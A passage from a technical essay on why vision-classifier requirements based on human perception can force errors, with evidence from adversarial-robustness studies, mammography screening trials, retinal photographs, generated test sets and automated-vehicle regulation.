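and it gives the same label to a pedestrian in plain view and an empty kerb. If the right answer changes halfway along, the classifier is wrong about at least 200 of the 401 photographs. People may disagree about the faintest figures, but that doesn't help, because the two ends are clear.

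Counting pairs understates the problem. Only one of the 400 neighbouring pairs has different right answers, so q is 0.25 percent and the bound of q/2 is 0.125 percent. The problem arises because the rule allows no exceptions. If the classifier could change its answer on 1 percent of neighbouring pairs, it could change four times along the series, and a correct classifier needs to change only once.

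A stricter test of human vision does not remove the problem. Suppose people's sensitivity (d′) to each step is 0.05. In a forced choice between two images, they would be right 51.4 percent of the time, which an experimenter could not distinguish from guessing in 100 trials. If sensitivity adds up along the series, 100 such steps give a d′ of 5, and people would almost never be wrong when comparing the first image with the last.

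Hu and colleagues measure every change from the unaltered original, so their requirements do not link one altered image to the next, and the total change must stay within the tolerated range. An engineer who used altered images that had passed the test as new originals would lose that protection.

### Digits that change under a guarantee

Tests with handwritten digits show that a classifier can ignore too much. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, begin with a classifier that gives every image the same label. No attacker can change its answer, but it is useless because it cannot distinguish between images. They argue that engineers need to control accuracy, sensitivity to irrelevant changes, and invariance to relevant ones.

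A more realistic example is a digit classifier that first turns every pixel black or white, with the cut-off at half brightness. Small changes rarely push a pixel across the cut-off, so the classifier resists most attacks. But the conversion can turn an image that a person reads as a 1 and another that a person reads as a 4 into the same image, and then no later stage can tell them apart.

Jacobsen and colleagues also use a geometrical task that resembles building a classifier to ignore whatever people cannot see. The classifier must decide whether a point with 500 coordinates lies on a sphere of radius 1 or one of radius 1.3, but it measures the distance from the centre with only 490 of the coordinates. It is right about nearly all ordinary test points, because the ten hidden coordinates contribute on average only 2 percent of the squared distance. But if a point on the inner sphere has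 hidden coordinates that are all zero, raising one of them to 0.83 increases its distance to √(1 + 0.69) = 1.3. This moves the point to the outer sphere without changing the classifier's answer. An attacker who knows which coordinates are hidden can exploit this error, although random testing would hardly ever reveal it.

Tramèr and colleagues call this kind of failure *excessive invariance*. By their definition, it occurs when a classifier labels an image x correctly and gives the same label to an altered image x* within a distance ε of x, but people label the two images differently. Images that people cannot label do not count. Without the limit on distance, any digit that the classifier misread would qualify.

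They then show why no choice of ε avoids both kinds of error. Let ε* be the distance from x to the nearest image with a different right answer. Because no practical distance matches human labels perfectly, other images with the same right answer as x can lie further away than ε*. A bound at ε* or below leaves the classifier free to misread those images, while a bound above ε* includes an image for which the answer should change.

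Researchers tested this with a program that took digits from MNIST and found the closest training image of a different digit, allowing small rotations and shifts. The program then altered each original to look more like that image, within a fixed limit. In one case, changing 20 pixels turned a 3 into a 5. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people labelled the results, mixed with unaltered digits, and an alteration succeeded if at least 70 percent of them agreed on a new label. When each pixel could change by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, the program succeeded with 37 percent of its digits and the researcher with 88 percent.

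A mathematical proof guaranteed that one of the tested classifiers would label 87 percent of the standard test digits correctly, however an attacker changed the pixels within that bound. On the program's 100 altered digits, it matched the original labels 96 percent of the time but people's labels only 60 percent (63 percent in another passage of the paper). On the handmade digits, it matched people's labels 12 percent of the time, about the rate expected from guessing among ten digits.

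The proof correctly guarantees that the answer will stay the same, but for many of these digits the answer should have changed. The forced-error bound predicts roughly this result. If the classifier was right about the originals, all the forced errors fall on the altered images and make up a share of at least q + r − 1. With q = 0.37 and r = 0.96, that minimum is 33 percent, and Tramèr and colleagues observed 37 to 40 percent.

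An ordinary network agreed with people more often than robust classifiers did. On digits that the program had altered within the 0.4 bound and that people now labeled differently, the ordinary network matched people's new label 51 percent of the time. Binary-ABS, a robust classifier that had resisted standard attacks on 60 percent of digits at the same bound, matched it 8 percent of the time. A classifier trained to withstand changes of only up to 0.2 also did worse than the ordinary network on digits altered by 0.3 or more.

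People supplied the right answers in these experiments, so none of the errors came from human misses. They came from the distance measure, which placed a 3 and a 5 close enough together to count as the same. The experiments are good evidence of what happens when a classifier is required to ignore changes that matter, but they do not show how often a requirement based on human experiments would include such changes.

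Changes to training can partly correct these errors. Tramèr and colleagues found that slightly rotating and shifting the training digits made robust classifiers agree more with people, though these classifiers still did worse than the ordinary network. *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023) reports relatively high robustness to both kinds of attack when classifiers were trained on both at once rather than one after the other. That work used human labels because the program in earlier work had not assigned the new labels correctly.

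### The same failure in natural photographs

Tramèr and colleagues expected the same trade-off in photographs but could not test it fully, because no classifier at the time was robust enough to large changes. They showed that Euclidean distance fails as a measure of visible change in ImageNet photographs, as it did for the pedestrian and the grain. Replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple produced a distance of 19, but random noise at the same distance was imperceptible.

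They also suspected that some classifiers for CIFAR-10, a collection of very small photographs, already ignored too much. Two research groups had tried to make classifiers robust to shifts of up to 32 levels per colour value, but other work had shown that shifts of that size can turn a picture of one category into a picture of another.

*Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models* (2023) tests classifiers directly on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. A program gradually changes one photograph towards a second photograph of something else. At each step it calculates the direction in which the classifier's confidence changes fastest and moves at right angles to it, so the confidence hardly changes. The final image looks almost identical to the second photograph, but the classifier still responds as it did to the first. The confidence also stays nearly uniform along the straight line between the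 first photograph and the final image.

The chain argument predicts this outcome for a classifier that must keep the same answer after every small step. These networks showed it without any such rule, at least along the paths that the program found. But the program had to search for those paths, and a camera may never produce the images on them.

### Cancers that readers miss

Human misses matter more when the right answer does not come from people. In breast screening, later diagnoses show which mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) the readers got wrong. An *interval cancer* is one diagnosed after a negative screening and before the next one is due. According to *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*, these make up around 30 percent of cancers in screened women.

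The largest completed trial of software for reading mammograms included nearly 106,000 Swedish women. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report its final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. In one group, two radiologists read each examination without software. In the other, the software assigned each examination to one or two readers and helped them find suspicious areas.

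| | Two readers, no software | Readers with software |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |

A classifier that exactly reproduced the unaided readers' decisions would find 73.8 percent of the cancers, even if the images contained enough information to find more. The readers with software found more without raising more false alarms, so they were not just more willing to say "cancer". Their ability to tell cancer from non-cancer, measured by d′, rose from about 2.8 to 3.0.

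The figures are for radiologists assisted by software, not for software alone. The difference in interval cancers could also be due to chance, since the 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio between the groups was 0.65 to 1.18. So some of the extra cancers found at screening might not have caused symptoms before the next appointment.

*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that the software, run on earlier mammograms from Norway, gave the highest of ten risk scores to about 45 percent of interval cancers. A newer version gave that score to 93.5 percent of the cancers that readers had found at screening, up from 87.1 percent, but did no better on the interval cancers. Many of these may have left no trace in the image, because interval cancers include fast-growing tumours that were not there at the time of screening and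 tumours that mammography could not show. Only the interval cancers that readers overlooked are errors that a better reading could have prevented.

In *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?* (Lång, Hofvind and colleagues, 2021), two experienced radiologists re-examined the earlier mammograms of 429 women with interval cancers and sorted them into true negatives, minimal signs and false negatives. They also checked whether the software had marked the right place, since a high score for the wrong spot would be luck. Human vision was still the standard for what was visible, so a case would count as a true negative even if the software had responded to something the radiologists could not see in hindsight.

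A Swedish trial, ScreenTrustMRI, instead used MRI, which finds more tumours than mammography but is too resource-intensive to offer to everyone (Gudmundsson, 2026, *AI pekar ut högriskgrupp för cancer efter normalt mammografisvar*). Software identified 1,315 women at high risk whose mammograms readers had judged negative, and the researchers compared those who had an additional MRI with those who did not. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports that over 27 months, late detection (an interval cancer, an invasive tumour larger than 15 millimetres or spread to the lymph nodes) occurred in 26.1 per 1,000 women without MRI and 4.8 per 1,000 with it.

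The additional scans prevented 19.4 interval cancers per 1,000 women, so the rate without them must have been at least that high. This is 11 times the rate among women screened without software in the larger trial, although the two trials differed in participants and length of follow-up. The software found useful information in images that readers had labelled "negative".

The software may not have detected tumours, however. It estimates risk, and it could have responded to a type of healthy tissue in which cancer is more likely to develop or be missed. Some of the readers' answers may have been right if the classifier's labels are "tumour visible" and "no tumour visible", but they were a poor reference for these women if the labels are "needs an MRI" and "does not need an MRI".

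### Retinas and altered photographs

Radiologists know what a tumour looks like, but eye doctors knew of no visible sign of a patient's sex in a photograph of the retina. In 2018, Poplin and colleagues at Google trained a neural network to predict sex from these photographs. Given one photograph of a man's retina and one of a woman's, it ranked them correctly about 97 percent of the time. The labels came from patients' records, so they did not depend on anyone's reading of the image.

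If each man's photograph is paired with a woman's, the right answers differ in every pair, so q is 1. A classifier that gives both photographs in each pair the same answer is then wrong about exactly half the photographs. If doctors respond to both photographs in a pair in the same way, a requirement based on their responses would rule out the network's main achievement.

The right label for an altered photograph is known because somebody made the alteration. In 2017, Nightingale, Wade and Watson showed people photographs of real scenes, some of which the researchers had edited by, for example, adding or removing objects. People recognised only about 60 percent of the edited ones. If the labels are "authentic" and "altered", an original and its edited version always have different right labels, even when people cannot tell them apart.

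Software can look for traces of alteration that mean nothing to a viewer. JPEG compression processes a picture in blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, and a region pasted in from another file may have a different compression history from its surroundings. If an engineer applied the JPEG limit of 0.94 from the car experiment to a classifier that detects alterations, the classifier would have to give the same answers after compression heavy enough to destroy this evidence.

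### Hidden features that deserve to be ignored

Engineers do have good reason to make classifiers ignore some of what people cannot see. Tramèr and colleagues cite work by Ilyas and colleagues that traced adversarial examples to features that help predict the label in new images from the same collection but that tiny changes to an image can reverse.

A simplified version of a model in their paper shows how this can happen. Suppose an image has 10,000 faint cues, each of which averages +0.01 for an elephant and −0.01 for a clock, with much larger random variation. No single cue is useful, but their sum is informative. An attacker who lowers every cue by 0.02 shifts the elephant's average to that of a clock. A classifier that depends on these cues will then misclassify the picture, but a person who cannot see them will still recognize the elephant. In this case, copying human vision would make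 the classifier safer.

But a feature can be easy to see and hard for an attacker to change, yet still be unreliable. Another feature in the same model has a value of either +1 or −1, so small changes cannot reverse it. It might match the right label 95 percent of the time in a curated image set, but only 50.5 percent of the time outside it. Tramèr and colleagues give the number of bright pixels in a digit as a real example. It helps to identify an 8 in MNIST, but is presumably little help in recognizing digits in general.

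To decide whether a classifier should use a feature, it is therefore better to test whether the feature still predicts the right answer in images from a different source than whether people can see it. In 2021, Korot and colleagues trained another network to tell a patient's sex from retinal photographs. It was right for 86.5 percent of photographs from the collection used for training and 78.6 percent of a small set from an eye hospital. The hidden feature is real but less dependable in diseased eyes, since the network was right for 85.4 percent of the hospital's healthy eyes but only 69.4 percent of those with disease at the fovea.

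Even a dependable feature does not determine how a classifier should respond to tampering. An attacker can edit a photograph of a man's retina until it has the features of a woman's, but the patient is still a man. The classifier should give the same answer for the original and edited photographs of one patient, and different answers for photographs of a man and a woman, even if the pixels differ by the same amount in both pairs and doctors see no difference in either. An engineer has to know where each image came from to write a requirement that separates the two cases.

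## Requirements that do not inherit human misses

A requirement based on human vision is useful as long as it allows a classifier to be right where people are wrong. Hu and colleagues did not intend their requirements to prevent this. In 2020 they described them as part of the minimal behaviour to expect of a vision system, and in 2022 they wrote that such systems should "at the minimum" classify objects consistently under changes that do not affect human perception.

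Hu and colleagues needed people to view altered photographs for only about 1,000 seconds per kind of change, whereas they estimate that labelling a training set of 100,000 images takes about 600,000 seconds. The results also justify testing visible changes, which are much stronger than a pixel-change bound allows. Such tests can reveal weaknesses that others miss. One CIFAR-10 classifier ranked first of seven on a standard set of JPEG-compressed pictures, but only fifth for correctness-preservation when the test covered the whole range of changes that people tolerate.

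### Floors and ceilings

A requirement is a *floor* if it sets the least a classifier must do and lets it do better, and a *ceiling* if a classifier can meet it only by making mistakes. An engineer can tell them apart by asking whether a classifier that is always right would pass.

"Recognise a car in any fog through which people can recognise it" sets a minimum standard. A classifier that is always right meets it, and it may also find cars in thicker fog. "Do not react to a difference that people overlook" limits performance to what people can notice, so a classifier fails if it gives the two road photographs their correct labels.

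The same rule can be a floor for one image and a ceiling for another. Suppose a classifier must keep its label under frost with a Δv of up to 0.84. This is a floor for a large car that stays recognisable. But if the labels include "view unclear" and the frost completely covers a distant pedestrian, the right answer changes from "pedestrian ahead" to "view unclear", and the rule becomes a ceiling.

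A requirement that sets a floor on performance can set it too low. The fog rule, for example, does not require a classifier to find any car that people miss. An engineer can fix this by adding a stricter requirement. Adding requirements cannot fix one that sets a ceiling on performance, because the classifier would still have to make mistakes to meet it.

### Specifying the observer

When human answers are the only record of what a picture shows, an engineer can avoid most of the misses described in earlier sections by specifying how the observers must look.

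Observers should be free to move their eyes and take their time, which removes most crowding and helps with difficult pictures. To test whether two images look different, the experimenter should alternate them in the same place without a blank between them, so that any change produces a sudden signal. People occasionally miss a change even then, so the experimenter should also mark where it is. Frost and noise alter every pixel, so the mark should then go on the object that determines the label. Observers should also have to choose between the images, because people who say they noticed nothing may still have information that helps them choose.

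Asking people to compare two images shows only whether they can see a difference. To find out whether the difference matters, the experimenter should show each image alone, with the same place marked, and ask for its label. A pair of images belongs under an invariance requirement only if the two labels match.

Using several observers protects against one person's lapses, but the result depends on how the engineer combines their answers. If five people each miss 30 percent of pedestrians independently, all five will miss the same pedestrian only 0.2 percent of the time. But if each raises a false alarm on 5 percent of empty roads, at least one will do so on 23 percent. In practice their misses will not be independent, because some pictures are hard for everyone. A better method is to have each observer make the same choice between two images several times, with the images in random order.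 Someone who is guessing has only about a one in a thousand chance of getting all ten out of ten right. An observer who gets all ten right has probably seen a real difference, even if the other four are guessing.

Careful observation takes much longer than a glance, and the engineer needs many pairs to show that relevant changes are rare. If observers find none among n randomly chosen pairs, the engineer can be 95 percent confident only that the true share is below about

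3/n.

Showing that fewer than 1 pair in 1,000 contains a relevant change takes about 3,000 pairs. If three observers each spend 20 seconds on every pair, that is 50 hours of viewing for one kind of change.

### Taking the right answer from elsewhere

Even careful observers cannot see everything in an image, as the retinal photographs showed. Where possible, the right answer should therefore come from a source other than a person looking at the image.

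The correct answer for a street scene could come from a second camera close to the kerb or a photograph taken before the fog came down. Both require extra equipment or planning, and somebody has to match the two views. A simulator records every object's position and can draw a street with and without a pedestrian while keeping everything else identical. However, a classifier may respond differently to simulated images than to photographs, so the engineer also needs some photographs. In medicine, a later diagnosis can supply the answer, but it may take years.

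These sources can also set an impossible standard. A pedestrian completely hidden behind a van is still in the scene, but no classifier can find the pedestrian from that image alone. A simulator can count how many of the pedestrian's pixels are visible. A later diagnosis doesn't show how much of a cancer was visible earlier, so researchers asked radiologists to re-examine the earlier mammograms of women with interval cancers.

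### Pairing what to ignore with what to notice

Every rule about changes that a classifier must ignore needs a matching rule about changes that it must notice. With f for the classifier and O for the right answer, as before, the two rules are:

- must-ignore: if O(x) = O(x′), then f(x) = f(x′) = O(x)
- must-notice: if O(x) ≠ O(x′), then f(x) = O(x) and f(x′) = O(x′)

Under both rules the classifier has to be right about both images. Matching labels alone are not enough, since they could both be wrong.

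The engineer should score the two rules separately, because a classifier that never changes its answer can pass 96 percent of the earlier set of 10,000 pairs while failing all 400 must-notice pairs.

For gradual changes such as frost, the engineer can also shrink the tolerated range near the point where the right answer changes. Let t be the limit from the human experiment, r(x) the lowest strength known to change the right answer for image x, and m a safety margin below 1. The limit for that image is then

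t(x) = min(t, m × r(x)).

Suppose t is 0.84, and careful observers can no longer identify a particular distant pedestrian once the frost reaches a Δv of 0.50. With a margin of 0.8, the classifier only has to keep its label up to a Δv of 0.40. The margin is necessary because a different pattern of frost might hide the pedestrian sooner. But the margin also allows the classifier to fail between 0.40 and 0.50, where the pedestrian is usually still visible. The engineer should measure accuracy in that interval too, even without setting a pass mark.

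This method does not work for adding or removing objects. Painting out the pedestrian in the road photograph gives a Δv close to zero, so the permitted range would shrink almost to nothing. Must-ignore rules based on human data should therefore apply only to a list of named degradations, such as noise and blur, and only at the strengths tested. Even changes that seem similar to these may not belong on the list. In the 2020 paper, Hu and colleagues left open how to specify requirements for shadows that cover part of an object, although people can often still recognise it.

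### A specification for a pedestrian detector

The table applies these rules to a classifier with the labels "pedestrian ahead", "road clear" and "view unclear". "Careful observers" are people tested under the conditions described above.

| Change | Required response | Source of truth | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise or blur that leaves the pedestrian identifiable | Keep "pedestrian ahead" | Record of the scene, with careful observers setting the limit for each image | Increase the strength in steps up to the limit |
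| Fog or frost that eventually hides the pedestrian | Change from "pedestrian ahead" to "view unclear" | Careful observers who know where to look | Increase the strength in steps and record where the label changes |
| Pedestrian removed from the kerb | Change to "road clear" | Simulator | Classify both versions separately, with the pedestrian at several distances |
| Post box of the same size in place of the pedestrian, next to a bin | Change to "road clear" | Simulator | Repeat with the bin at several distances |
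| Pedestrian in different clothes, or lying down instead of standing | Keep "pedestrian ahead" | Simulator and staged photographs | Score each group separately |
| Shadows, posters of people or bins added to an empty road | Keep "road clear" | Record of the scene | Count false alarms per hour of driving |

The second row needs some tolerance because observers will disagree about exactly when the pedestrian disappears. Near that point, the test should accept either label.

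The third and fourth rows would expose a classifier that had copied the effects of change blindness or crowding. The fifth would expose failures on rare cases, such as people who have fallen, that a good average could hide. To show that its error rate in one group is below 1 percent, the classifier needs to pass about 300 pairs without a mistake. Testing four groups of pedestrians at five distances therefore takes about 6,000 pairs, which are far easier to produce with a simulator than with a camera.

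These tests use ordinary variations. If someone might alter images on purpose, the engineer also needs a guided search for changes that fool the classifier, with new labels for the altered images it finds.

### The cost of reacting to everything

A classifier that outputs "pedestrian ahead" for every image never misses a pedestrian, but it would make a car undriveable. Even a low false-alarm rate can be a problem when pedestrians are rare. Suppose one road scene in 1,000 has a pedestrian in the vehicle's path, and a classifier detects 99 percent of these pedestrians but raises a false alarm in 1 percent of the other scenes. In 100,000 scenes, it will detect 99 of the 100 pedestrians and raise 999 false alarms, so only 9 percent of its warnings will be correct. On a test set where half the scenes contained pedestrians, 99 percent of the same classifier's warnings would be correct.

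In *Requirements Engineering for Artificial Intelligence*, Berry shows that the acceptable number of false alarms depends on how people will use the classifier. In one example, a program searches 1,000 images for the 200 that contain stop signs. It returns 400 images, including 190 of the 200. Its *recall*, the share of images with signs that it finds, is 95 percent, but its *precision*, the share of returned images that contain a sign, is only 47.5 percent. This is good enough for collecting training images, because people can discard the mistakes and have to check 400 images instead of 1,000. In a moving car, nobody has time to check, so the car would keep stopping for no reason and drivers behind could hit it.

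Berry therefore suggests requiring a program in a vehicle to match or beat people's recall and precision at the same task. Berry guesses that both are about 99 percent for stop signs.

These thresholds are meant as minimums, but the precision threshold can penalize a program for finding things people miss if people also supply the right answers. If everyone who labels the test images overlooks the same half-hidden sign, a correct detection of it will count as a false alarm and lower the program's measured precision. To avoid this, the engineer can have careful observers re-examine every apparent false alarm before counting it.

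Berry also argues that a program with human-level recall and precision will cause no more accidents than a person. That doesn't follow, because two drivers can miss the same number of signs but at junctions with very different amounts of traffic.

### How test generators check their labels

Image generators can now produce test pictures in large numbers, but engineers still have to make sure that each picture matches its label. *Stress-Testing Visual Recognition and Reasoning in the Goldilocks Zone* (Sivakumar, Ferraro and Gokhale, 2026) describes a system that does this without people. It starts with a caption such as "a photo of a dragonfly". A language model then rewrites the caption to add something to the scene or to change the object's appearance or the setting, but must keep the word "dragonfly". A second language model filters out implausible captions, and an image generator draws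 the rest. An object detector then discards any picture in which it finds no dragonfly. From the remaining pictures, the system keeps the one that a test classifier gets most wrong, and repeats the process up to three times with further additions to the caption.

The resulting pictures reduced the accuracy of image classifiers by about 45 percent. Plain generated pictures of the same objects reduced it by no more than 1 percent, so the classifiers were not failing simply because the pictures were artificial.

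Sivakumar and colleagues checked the detector by asking seven people to judge 699 generated pictures, about 100 each. Participants said whether they could see the labelled object, the object a classifier had reported, both or neither. They agreed with the detector about the labelled object in 521 pictures. The detector rejected 99 pictures in which the person saw the labelled object and accepted 79 in which the person did not.

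Sivakumar and colleagues conclude that the detector is a suitable substitute for human checks, and report a figure of 84 percent, which the main text calls recall and the supplement calls precision. The counts fit precision, since a recall of 84 percent would mean the detector rejected hardly any of the pictures without the object. If the figure is precision, the detector accepted about 494 pictures, and the person who checked them judged that 16 percent did not show the object.

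That is a high error rate for a test set. If 16 percent of the labels are wrong, a classifier that is always right will score only 84 percent. Choosing the pictures that a classifier gets most wrong may increase the share of bad labels, because a classifier is likely to "fail" on a picture labeled "dragonfly" that contains no dragonfly. Label errors at this rate could explain a substantial part of the reported drop in accuracy, but not all of it.

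Only one person judged each picture, so some of the disagreements may be human mistakes. Using a detector in place of people avoids human misses, but the detector's own mistakes then affect which pictures remain. In one example, it rejected a dragonfly that was hard to see against a turtle, although a hard-to-see object is a useful test if a person can still find it.

When testing how well a model answers questions about a picture, Sivakumar and colleagues also keep only questions whose answer is a physical object. They exclude questions about colour, number, position or time, because editing the caption could change the right answer. This is a way of listing the relevant changes in advance. For ImageNet-D, another collection of generated test pictures, people check the images instead.

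### The careful and competent driver

Regulators also use human performance as a standard for automated vehicles. In Great Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish safety principles aimed at making these vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. *Automated vehicles* (2026), the government's consultation on a draft of the principles, sets safety equivalent to that of such drivers as the minimum. The draft also requires vehicles to predict and detect hazards, without limiting this to hazards a person would notice.

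The government argues that this is a higher standard than the average driver, since the average includes people who are distracted, drunk or otherwise impaired. Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence thought it too low for machines. The government decided against a higher standard partly because nobody had defined one that it could measure. It also rejected a numerical target, such as a percentage reduction in collisions, because too few self-driving vehicles would be on British roads to show whether they had met it. The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026).

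International rules use nearly the same phrase, requiring an automated system to match or exceed the performance of a competent human driver (UN News, 2026). Manufacturers must also keep monitoring the system's performance on the road. A United Nations forum adopted these rules, the first global regulations for fully autonomous vehicles, in June 2026, with support from the United States, China, the European Union, Japan and Britain. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that officials expect them to take effect in January 2027. UN Regulation No. 185, the version for countries that recognise one another's vehicle approvals, covers passenger and goods vehicles (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

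The regulation does not specify how a manufacturer should show this. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises proposed guidance that uses the competent and careful driver as a general comparison. Manufacturers would explain how they apply it, using a model of a driver, a list of expected behaviours or both. The forum was due to consider the guidance in November 2026 and could adopt it in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

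An older UN rule, Regulation 157, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. In situations where the rule sets no specific test, the system must reduce risk "at least to the level" that a competent and careful driver could, as *Revised monitoring and control tests and assessment of ALKS against those tests* quotes it. The regulation includes two mathematical models of such a driver, which help determine which collisions a person could have prevented.

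Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, describe two models of how a driver responds when another car cuts in. The first simulates a driver who notices the car once it has moved more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane, then takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. At 100 kilometres an hour, the driver travels about 32 metres during that delay. This driver brakes only if a collision is less than 2 seconds away. The second model simulates a driver who brakes gently as a risk develops and harder if a crash becomes imminent.

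Olleja and colleagues tested both models on 38 near-crashes recorded in the cars of American volunteers. They reconstructed each event on a computer and replaced the driver's braking with the model's. The first model generally reacted later than the real drivers and crashed in three of the events. The second reacted much earlier, possibly because it was too sensitive to small sideways movements. The comparison is somewhat biased against the first model, because every driver in the sample had avoided a crash. But if regulators rely on a model that cannot prevent a collision that a real driver avoided, they may excuse an automated car for the same collision, and so hold it to a lower minimum standard than the phrase "competent and careful" suggests.

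Both standards appear to assume an attentive driver. The British draft says any human data used for comparison should represent drivers who are "unimpaired, not distracted and follow traffic rules". Olleja and colleagues interpreted the UN phrase similarly and used only near-crashes in which distraction was not a contributing factor.

But attentive drivers still miss things, including some of the pedestrians in Swan and colleagues' simulator. The first UN model, by contrast, detects every car that crosses its threshold and falls short of an ideal driver only in its delay and braking. A manufacturer that uses recordings of real drivers instead may set a standard that allows some missed pedestrians. The standard is a minimum, so the vehicle can exceed it by detecting them.
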